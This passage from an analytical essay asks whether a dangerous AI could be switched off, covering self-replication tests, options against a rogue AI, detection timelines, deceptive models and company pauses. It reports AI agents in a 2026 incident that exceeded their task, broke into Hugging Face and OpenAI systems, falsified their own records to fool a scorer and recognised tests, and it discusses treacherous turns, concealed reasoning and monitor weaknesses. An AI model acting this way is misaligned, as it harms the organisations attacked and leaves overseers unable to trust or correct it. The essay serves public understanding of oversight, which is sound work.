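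Each step in that chain took roughly an hour. If every copy made another each hour, one copy would become more than a million within a day, but in practice the worm could not spread that far because it would soon run out of machines with suitable hardware and an open flaw. The number of such machines matters far more than the model's speed, and that number can't be measured in a laboratory where the flaws were planted.

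Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, thinks people will soon be unable to shut down a rogue AI because it could copy itself to thousands of computers, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, replied that real company networks are much harder targets, even with a medium level of monitoring, and that sending 100 gigabytes through a network after every break-in would be very conspicuous. Live Science gives the size of one file in the study as about 119 gigabytes, which would take 16 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. O'Reilly's point about transfer size is strong for an ordinary office but weaker for a film studio or a cloud company, which may move files that large every day. It is weaker still for small models.

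Zhou and Freeman tested small models and published their results on 12 October 2026. One with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. They think small models may be months away from being able to spread across devices such as smart ovens and television boxes, with no central point to shut off. They expect such a replicator to spread slowly, taking days to double in number. If it doubled every three days, a single copy would still become about a thousand in a month.

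Their test of the full copying cycle supports a weaker conclusion. The Dispute Index reports that GLM-5.2, the only open-weight model to complete the cycle, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. The machines were simulated Android devices that accepted connections without a login, and Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real success. GLM-5.2 was too big for these devices and ran on a separate server, so turning off that server would have ended the experiment. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the tests involved no hacking and no self-replication. He is right that no model copied itself from device to device. Zhou and Freeman forecast that a small model will match GLM-5.2's skill by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate, but they call this a rough estimate.

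These tests make it hard to argue that an AI model couldn't spread across computers. They don't show whether one could do so against real defences, and all the models were following instructions.

### Stopping an AI that has already spread

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, considers a worst case in which an AI outside human control threatens humanity and has spread around the world, or soon will. He examines three options that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice, and finds none of them reliable.

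The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A single detonation produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150 detonations, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. Even then, the effect on computers is uncertain, because a windowless building with metal walls cuts the field inside to about a tenth. The power grid is more exposed, and people would need it to fight whatever was left of the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for the start of an attack on them.

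Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, although hospitals, banks and much else depend on it. The United States might start with the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run them have their headquarters in the country. But other computers store copies of the information, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Breaking all the physical connections would mean disabling more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but the rest would take other routes. Any of these measures would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from each machine, and organise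 that work without the internet.

Vermeer's last option is to send other AI programs after the rogue one. Some would spread and use up the computing power it needs, and others would find its copies and delete them. He considers this more promising, partly because these programs could have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to find machines wherever it could. But nobody has built such programs, and any given enough freedom to succeed might themselves escape control.

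His pessimism applies to a late stage. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres, because he wanted options with global reach, but he says local measures would probably be better wherever the authorities can identify specific targets. He also thinks that countries that had planned together would have more options. Finding the targets may be difficult. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need.

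Those who think an AI with many copies could still be switched off can point to the hardware. A thousand running copies of a trillion-parameter model need about eight thousand accelerators, and somebody owns each of those chips and pays for its electricity. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and large data centres are easy to find. If governments kept track of the chips and could order data centres to disconnect them, they could stop most of the world's large models without disrupting the rest of the internet. This is a strong argument for the biggest systems, and nobody would need to find every copy of a file.

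Whether one action could stop every copy depends on governments cooperating and on chips staying scarce. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an escaped AI might run in a rogue state's data centre, or as smaller copies on stolen computers. In the first case the chips would be easy to find, but their owner would refuse to turn them off. The licensed chips that the Center for a New American Security has proposed might help in that case. But The Indian Express warns that such changes to chip design could take years, and the chips already in use would still lack the licensing mechanism.

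Whether small copies on stolen computers would be dangerous depends on how much a small model can do. Today the most capable models need far more hardware than a household has, which limits where they could run unnoticed. But the UK AI Security Institute notes that the cost of developing a model with any given level of ability has fallen quickly, and the Qwen model that crossed four countries ran on one graphics processor. If a model with dangerous abilities can one day run on that little hardware, a register of data centres will no longer list all the places where it could run.

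## Whether anyone would know in time

A person with a working switch still has to learn that they should press it. Wiener explained why this can be hard. He called human action "a feedback action", meaning that a person acts, observes the result and corrects the next action. Someone who can't observe the result can still act, but no longer has control.

He compared this with locomotor ataxia. A patient with this illness may have sound muscles and motor nerves but can't stand up, because the patient no longer gets signals from the muscles and tendons about what position the body is in or whether it is about to fall. Ataxia can disable a person as badly as paralysis does. Similarly, an operator who has a working off switch but gets no warning can be as helpless as one whose switch is broken.

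Wiener's other example is an ordinary bottle factory. Its owner programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because of a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory wasn't clever, and nothing about its output was hidden. He could have stopped it on any day of those six months, and if he had compared bottles made with bottles sold each week, he would have known to stop it in time to avoid bankruptcy.

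Faster machines make the problem worse. Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand whatever their machines do, but he thought they might not understand it until long after a machine had finished its task.

### The time available

The premise of warning amounts to an inequality:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time to irreversible harm

Detection time runs from when the system begins the course of action that would end in catastrophe until somebody who can act on the danger understands that it exists. An alarm doesn't count as detection if nobody reads it or if the reader mistakes it for a harmless fault. Decision time runs from detection until somebody gives the order to stop the system, and stopping time runs from the order until the last process that matters has halted. The time available also starts when the system begins that course of action,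 and it ends when stopping the system would no longer prevent the catastrophe, which may be long before anybody is hurt.

Wiener mentions a car that hits a wall before its driver can react. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 28 metres a second, so a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels 42 metres before touching the brake. If the wall is 40 metres away when it comes into view, better brakes would not prevent the crash. Likewise, a faster kill switch reduces the time it takes to stop an AI, but not the time it takes people to notice that they should.

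Switching off an AI system stops only the harm that depends on the system running. If it is sending millions of fraudulent emails, the emails stop when it does. But suppose it helps somebody make and release a new pathogen, and ten people catch it. If the number of cases doubles every five days, there will be about 10,000 after 50 days, whether or not anyone turned the system off on the first day. People would have to fight the disease with vaccines and quarantine.

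Whether a leak can be undone depends on what was leaked. A stolen password becomes worthless once its owner changes it, but people who have learned the design of a weapon can't be made to forget it. Exposing a faked attack might also come too late to end a war. If an AI system faked an attack by one country on another and the second country fired back, the first would then have a real attack to answer.

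The time available to prevent this kind of harm runs out at the release, the leak or the first shot, so the warning has to come during the preparations, when there is less to see.

### What people noticed in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provides dates for most of these terms. The main record is OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. They had access to an internal store of software packages, which some of them turned into a message board and a route to the internet.

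| Date | What happened | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents use the message board and reach the internet during training | An internal team sees some of this |
| 27 June | Agents probe the research network | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The package store has failed under the agents' traffic | Responders find that agents had taken administrator control, shut the store down and rebuild it |
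| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, a day after testing resumes | Nobody at OpenAI responds |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | It does not know whose AI is responsible |
| 19 July | Agents break further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert arrives at 12:03 UTC; responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
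| 20 July | OpenAI compares evidence with Hugging Face | OpenAI identifies its own agents as the likely attackers |

The agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, more than eight days before the alert on 19 July. Responders then took another five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. Starting immediately would have shortened the time between the first extraction and the response by less than 3 per cent. That delay still mattered, because during it the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets and created an administrator account for themselves.

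OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the agents' attack on Hugging Face. Even the alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI. The company had contacted Hugging Face two days earlier, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, it connected the agents to the attack after responders found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the passwords because an attacker had taken them.

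The victim noticed much sooner. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI models sorting through the company's security signals flagged the intrusion. The company then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. AI can therefore speed up detection as well as harm. But the break-in had spread over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

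Hugging Face could lock the agents out, but it could not turn them off. On 16 July it still did not know which model was behind them, or whether somebody had tampered with a commercial model or was running an open-weight one. For four days after the disclosure, the public knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked a major company, but nobody knew which system to switch off. Detecting an attack fully therefore includes tracing it to its source.

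Stopping took a while too, partly because a company can lose track of copies on its own machines. OpenAI blocked new runs of the test by 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible. Then it found one more version, which was getting little use, and shut that down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

Other gaps that year were longer. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had opened files belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, on 18 June, at least six weeks earlier. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into outside organisations in incidents dating back to April, though a company may know about an incident for some time before disclosing it.

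OpenAI has since set itself much shorter response times. AI monitors read the agents' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers. It says this monitoring would have caught the July attack in time, which is plausible, but it already knew the details of the attack when it made that claim.

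The 30-minute rule will also take a lot of staff time if the monitors are often wrong. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents and the monitors wrongly flag 1 per cent of them. At half an hour each, staff would spend 150 hours dismissing the 300 false alarms. People with that many alarms to check start dismissing them more quickly, including the real ones. The company could make the monitors less sensitive, but then they would miss more real problems.

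### Systems that hide what they are doing

The owner of the bottle factory only had to look, but looking may not be enough if the system conceals what it is doing. Nick Bostrom described the most worrying version of this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and called it the treacherous turn. In his scenario, a system has aims its makers would object to, and it understands that they would change it or turn it off if they found out. While it is weak, its best course is to behave exactly as they wish, but it has no reason to keep pretending once it is strong enough that they can no longer stop it.

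The makers would see a system that behaved better as it became more capable, and would give it more responsibility. The improvement in its behaviour would be real, but it would not show whether the system was misaligned. Suppose that 10 of 100 systems are misaligned, and that every sound system passes a safety test. If each misaligned system has a one in ten chance of passing, about 91 systems pass and about one of those is misaligned, so the test cuts the risk from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the misaligned systems all recognise the test and behave well during it, all 100 pass, and the risk is still 10 per cent.

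A treacherous turn is hard to carry out. The AI has to know when people are watching, hide its intentions every time, and judge correctly when it is strong enough to act. If it overestimates its strength, it will act too early and warn people of the danger. A sceptic can reasonably expect early schemers to be clumsy. However, operators who catch the clumsy ones may be left with the careful ones, particularly if they train each new model until it stops failing the tests.

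To keep up such an act, a model must first be able to recognise a test. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. The agents in the Hugging Face attack knew they were taking ExploitGym and had read the research paper that describes it.

Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that at least a fifth of the agents they studied were clearly interested in altering the record of what they had done. The agents had concluded from the research paper that an automatic scorer would read this record and fail them for cheating,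 but OpenAI used no such scorer. About 7 per cent of the records contained false outputs that agents had inserted. As far as the researchers could tell, these were all small trials.

So the agents did try to deceive, but their target was mostly a program that would mark their work. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents planning to hide from people. They also found that some agents stated in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and went ahead anyway. This is far from a treacherous turn, in which the system would have hidden such reasoning. OpenAI also found that its models can be over a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure when they run with the instructions and software of its public products. A treacherous system would show the opposite pattern, behaving well in tests and badly in public use.

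OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read, but the outside researchers found altered outputs in the records OpenAI gave them. Both can be right if the monitors read different logs from the ones the researchers received. If they read the same logs, a monitor could have been reading outputs that an agent had made up.

None of the agents tried to alert a person in July 2026. Roughly 1,200 of them used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. One agent decided that what it saw was malicious and stayed out, and a handful considered reporting the misbehaviour. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. This is a reason not to rely on one AI system to raise the alarm about another, though it might help a good deal if developers gave agents a reporting channel and trained them to use it.

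The remaining option is to read the agents' reasoning. Current models work through a problem in words before acting, and in the Hugging Face case the agents were remarkably frank in doing so. They went to great trouble to falsify the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, although a scorer with full access could have read that too. OpenAI's new monitoring relies on agents being this frank.

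Models don't always reveal so much in their reasoning. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a model used the hint to choose its answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. The same year, OpenAI researchers penalized a model in training whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat, and the model learned to cheat without revealing the plan. Developers can avoid training models this way, but a monitor that finds nothing wrong in a model's reasoning still gives only limited reassurance.

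There is also far too much reasoning for people to read. The outside researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Even if each were only a million fragments long, one person reading full-time would need more than 30 years to read them all. The researchers gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they took a while to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but said they might not have noticed if it had.

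### Whether smaller failures would come first

The best reply to all this is that people will only have to spot the smaller failures that come before a catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, calls this idea "checkpoints for intervention" and treats it as one of the three most popular counterarguments in public debate. In its strongest form, the argument is that weaker systems will come before any system able to cause a catastrophe, and will fail in smaller ways, by cheating in tests, breaking into a server or moving money they shouldn't touch. Each failure gives people a chance to step in, and a catastrophe can happen only if they miss every chance.

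A modest chance of success at each checkpoint adds up over many checkpoints. If people have a 30 per cent chance of noticing a failure and dealing with its cause at each of ten independent checkpoints, they will fail at all ten only about 3 times in 100. Engineers have made flying very safe in roughly this way, by investigating crashes and near misses and changing the aircraft or procedures after each one.

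METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. The list includes only failures that somebody noticed, so it can't show what share of failures people catch.

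The Hugging Face attack partly supports the argument. The damage was limited. The agents copied four private code repositories, some internal data and many passwords, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models it offers the public. Both companies improved their monitoring afterwards, and OpenAI stopped using the research model and paused other work.

But the attack came after people had passed several checkpoints. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Somebody at OpenAI had seen part of the problem on 26 May, 27 June and 5 July. On the third occasion the company closed the hole it had found, but the agents found another within two days. Leaders responsible for incidents had not grasped that the agents were working together, so the repair fixed one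 software flaw and left the cause in place. The calculation with ten independent chances is too hopeful because people who misunderstand the first failure are likely to misunderstand the next one in the same way.

The agents also stopped only partly because people noticed them. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents on the message board stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process killed them unexpectedly, and nobody has explained what it was. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

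The agents' aims also limited the damage. Most of them were looking for information that would help them cheat in a test. One held a key that could delete or restart Hugging Face's servers, and decided not to use it because of the ethical risk. OpenAI says that the agents went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. By that account, they had this access by about 05:00 on 12 July, and the lockout came on the 13th. An attacker intent on destruction would have had most of a day to act. The warning would probably have come too late for Hugging Face, though the company might have recovered from backups. The loss of one company's servers is nowhere near a catastrophe as defined here.

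One of the outside researchers, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a guess, and the 44 incidents on METR's list are some reason to expect more warnings. But it could still prove right if models improve at concealment faster than people improve at detecting it. The checkpoints argument depends on failures staying visible as systems become more capable, and a record of visible failures can't establish that they will.

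Developers could run drills, as fire brigades do, to find out how quickly they would notice an incident. A company could have an agent misbehave on purpose, without telling the staff on duty, and time how long they take to stop it. OpenAI plans something close to this, with automatic probes that regularly check whether its alarms work. Drills would replace guesses about response time with measurements, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour their designers had thought of.

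## Whether anyone would press the switch

An operator can know what a system is doing and still leave it running, as OpenAI's on-call staff did after the alert of 27 June 2026. The premise of use is that the people in charge would stop a system once they knew it was dangerous. When British officials asked Oliver Sourbut whether "we" could just unplug a dangerous AI, he thought it was unclear who "we" were.

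### Who "we" are

The person closest to the switch is usually an engineer on duty. An engineer can end one agent's task in seconds, but senior managers decide whether to shut down a service that millions of people pay for, and they may be asleep or in another country. An engineer who shuts down the service will have to explain the loss to them the next morning if the alarm was false, and may have to even if the danger was real, because a catastrophe that didn't happen leaves little evidence.

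The company's board has the legal power to overrule the managers. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. This suggests that a board may be unable to use its powers when staff and investors oppose it, although the dispute was not about stopping a dangerous model.

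A government can overrule a company if it has the legal authority, but it can't shut down a data centre in a hostile country except by force or sabotage. Suppose two countries each run an AI system that has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe for everyone. If the chances are independent, the total risk is 9.75 per cent. A country that turns off only its own system bears the whole loss, and everyone still faces a 5 per cent risk from the other one. Turning both off would remove this risk, but each country would want to check that the other had done it.

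Officials have sometimes been quick to use a very disruptive switch. On 11 September 2001, after hijackers had flown airliners into the World Trade Center, Ben Sliney ordered every civil aircraft over the United States to land. It was his first day as national operations manager at the Federal Aviation Administration. About 4,500 aircraft were in the air, and almost all of them had landed within about three hours. Sliney gave the order without knowing how many more planes the hijackers had taken. However, the danger was clearly visible on television, and pilots and controllers already knew how to land a plane.

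### Six properties that make a system hard to unplug

Sourbut answered the officials with a list of six properties. Rapidity means that a system becomes powerful faster than people can react, and imperceptibility means that they don't notice its growing power or its harmful aims. Both weaken the premise of warning. Robustness means that the system has backups and no single point of failure, and expansionism means that it copies itself or grows. These two weaken the premise of reach.

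Defence includes weapons, hacking, propaganda and legal protection. A system that uses these against its operators violates the premise of non-interference. If the threat alone stops people from trying to turn it off, the premise of use fails instead.

Dependence, the last of the six properties, bears most directly on whether anyone would use the switch. People call a bank too big to fail when its collapse would ruin many others, and an AI system can become too important to stop in the same way. It doesn't have to be misaligned, or even very clever. In 2023 Sourbut expected dependence to be the first of the six to cause trouble with AI, and thought people's emotional ties to AI systems might matter as much as economic ones.

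### What stops when the system stops

Suppose a hospital starts using an AI system to write up its doctors' notes. In the first year, the secretaries are still there, and if the system stops, they have a backlog of typing. By the third year, most of the secretaries have left and the doctors see a quarter more patients. By the fifth, the pharmacy's software takes prescriptions straight from the notes, and nobody remembers how the old arrangement worked. Stopping the system would now mean cancelled appointments and patients going without their medicine. Each change saved money or time, and nobody decided to make the system impossible to turn off.

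An accident in July 2024 gave some idea of the damage a sudden shutdown can do. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, fewer than 1 per cent of those in use. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. The damage from a shutdown therefore depends heavily on how long recovery takes, which may be much longer than the shutdown itself.

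People who oppose a shutdown often have good reasons. A patient whose operation depends on the system may be right to think that stopping it could kill them. The patient, the hospital and the company selling the system all know exactly what they would lose. A shutdown might protect everyone alive, but the danger to each person is small and disputed, so few will call their congressman about it, and politicians will hear mostly from people who oppose the shutdown.

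An AI is much easier to shut down when there is a substitute. When Anthropic turned off its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it told developers that new sessions would run on another model, according to *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an article on the Estonian technology site am.ee. Requests that software sent directly to Fable 5 failed. Most customers needed a capable model rather than Fable 5 in particular. A substitute helps less if it shares the fault that made the first model dangerous, since people would then have to stop both.

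### Money and competitors

A simple rule describes when a shutdown is worth its cost. If p is the probability that leaving the system on leads to a catastrophe, L is the loss in that case, and C is the cost of a shutdown that would certainly prevent it, then shutting down is worthwhile when

p × L > C.

Suppose a shutdown would cost a company $1 billion. Its shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, say $1 trillion, so it pays them to shut the system down if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1 per cent. If the catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion, it pays the world to shut the system down if the chance is above 0.001 per cent. If the chance is between those two figures, a company that considers only its shareholders will leave the system on, even though the world would be better off with it shut down.

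Even the selfish company in this example should act on a one-in-a-thousand danger, so greed alone doesn't explain why managers would keep running a system they thought was likely to cause a catastrophe. They are more likely to convince themselves that the danger is smaller than it is. *Can we just pull the plug?* accuses AI companies of doing this. It argues that when they observed models planning to steal their own weights, they found a reason to dismiss each case, such as that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived. Those reasons may well have been correct at times, but a company with so much money at stake is a poor judge of them.

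Regulators can make the same mistake. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency let the planes keep flying, with new instructions for pilots, while Boeing worked on a repair. In March 2019 another one crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the plane within days, though they had the power to do so after the first crash.

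RAND's Michael Vermeer thinks companies have little reason to use a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build. "The incentives are just not aligned," he told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies have to decide in advance how they will respond, and that without the right policies they have "no prayer".

Two leading developers do have such policies, but with exceptions for competition. In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. There is a serious argument for this exception: if careful companies stop while careless ones carry on, the careless ones will build the most powerful systems. The example of the two countries also shows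 why a pause by one party has limited effect. But the exception also makes a pause least likely in a close race, when everyone is in the greatest hurry.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a threshold called Critical, which a model reaches in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human help. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that OpenAI's rules then require it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards of a Critical standard. OpenAI placed its first model at this level on 1 September 2026. By late October it was selling another, GPT-6.1 Terra, to all its Plus and Pro subscribers, and suggested using it to copy invoices into accounting software. The safeguards may be good enough to justify this, but OpenAI decides when the halt ends and also profits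 from selling the model.

### Attachment and persuasion

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had been talking to, with the newer GPT-5. Many users were upset, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then, the company said, only 0.1 per cent of users chose it on a given day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was hundreds of thousands of people.

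Users' attachment to GPT-4o delayed its retirement by six months but didn't prevent it. We can't infer from this case what would happen with a dangerous model, because nobody was claiming that GPT-4o might cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI could afford to keep it running. But users became attached to GPT-4o simply because it was pleasant to talk to, without any plan on its part to make itself hard to retire. Companies have good reason to make their models pleasant to talk to.

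Insiders can become attached too. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, came to believe that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and invited a lawyer to his home to represent it. Google said the evidence was against him, and later fired him. He was one of many people who tested LaMDA, but it was far weaker than today's models. If only one person has the password to a kill switch, that person's attachment to the AI could keep them from using it.

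A system could also argue against being turned off. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But giving to charity is very different from leaving on a machine that might be dangerous, and an engineer who knows that the machine may be manipulating them will be more suspicious than a donor. A company can also prevent the person who decides whether to turn the system off from talking to it.

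That precaution doesn't work when the decision is political. If a government were considering a shutdown, the system might be talking to a large share of the voters every day. It could give each of them a different argument against the shutdown, and its maker might let it, because the maker would lose money if the system were switched off.

### A loss of control with no moment of alarm

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes how people might lose control without the kind of foreseeable event discussed so far. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems fill all these roles better and more cheaply, institutions can do without most people and have less reason to serve them.

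People would still have votes and property, but Kulveit and colleagues think these would protect them less and less. A company that kept its human managers would lose business to one that didn't. Successful companies would have more money to influence the law, which would then favour more automation. No AI system would have to rebel or even disobey. Each new system would look like an improvement on the old one, and by the time people wanted to turn the systems off, they would depend on them for food.

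Countries that live off oil are a partial comparison. A government that gets most of its money from oil needs its citizens' taxes less and is often less accountable to them. Norway is an exception, probably in part because it was already a firmly established democracy when it found oil. That suggests people could keep control if they set up the right institutions before they lost their bargaining power.

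A sceptic can add that a slow process gives people decades to notice it, and that AI systems that do what their users ask could help them notice and organise. The paper argues how a loss of control could happen but does not measure how likely it is. But even a reliable kill switch is a poor remedy for a gradual loss of control, because there is no particular day when pressing it is clearly better than waiting.

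### When people did press it

In 2026 companies stopped or held back their own AI systems several times, at some cost to themselves.

| What stopped | Who stopped it | For how long | Known cost | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic, after an order from the US government | 12 June to 1 July; some US organisations got Mythos 5 back from 26 June | Customers lost the models; a stricter filter now blocks more harmless requests | Yes |
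| Training of OpenAI's latest models intended for release | OpenAI | Two weeks in summer; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | "Great cost and delays", with no sum given | Yes |
| Anthropic's outside cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier training environments | Anthropic | Several weeks for the training | Delay | The training pause has; the evaluations are unclear |
| Training and much other use of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | From late September to 1 October | Delay and a security overhaul | Yes |
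| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Permanently | A flagship model came out several weeks late | A successor came out on 17 November |

The Fable 5 order came from the US Commerce Department, which used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the two models, according to Kahn (2026) in Fortune. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect at once. The company had no reliable way to check who was a foreign national, so it disabled both models for every customer that day. Evidently, models can be switched off very fast when a government has the power to give an order and the company is willing to obey it.

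Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested eight other models, including weaker ones of its own, and all could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, officials shut down a model over an ability that was already widely available. They used the switch to prevent possible misuse by people, which is little evidence of whether they would act against a system that was itself misaligned.

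It was also an easy time to switch the model off. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, so customers had had only three days to come to rely on it, and all of Anthropic's other models stayed on. Even so, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the recall of a model available to hundreds of millions of people and warned that the same standard, applied across the industry, would halt nearly all new releases. The objections would surely have been stronger if customers had been using the model for three years.

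OpenAI's summer pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also hacked four other services during that incident. The pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and an automatic process strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI also stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code, but ChatGPT kept running throughout. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI resumed smaller training runs before the largest one so that it could check the models' behaviour first. The description of the costs in the table comes from OpenAI.

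The September pause was wider but shorter. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, blocked their internet access, and set teams of agents to try to break out of their restricted environments (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research disclosed further weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

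OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a company will hold back a valuable product before it harms the public. In tests, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which relies on a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, telling reporters that the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done.

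OpenAI had planned the release for October, and no law obliged it to cancel. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a heated battle with Anthropic for business customers at the time. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. So the company accepted a delay of between two and a half and seven weeks, depending on when in October the cancelled release would have happened. But a model whose release is held back may still be running inside the company, where much of the danger in 2026 arose.

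These cases refute the claim that nobody would ever press the switch. But the pauses were all short, and the companies kept selling other models. Nobody in 2026 had to turn off a system that hospitals or power companies couldn't do without. The largest pauses came only after agents had broken into somebody else's computers.

### Who the law would put in charge

Several governments have considered deciding in advance who can order a shutdown. California's legislature tried first, in 2024, with a bill called SB 1047. It would have applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Before training one, a developer would have needed a way to carry out a "full shutdown" of the model and of every copy and modified version under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to write down the conditions for doing so. Companies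 renting out large computing clusters would have needed a way to stop their customers' models.

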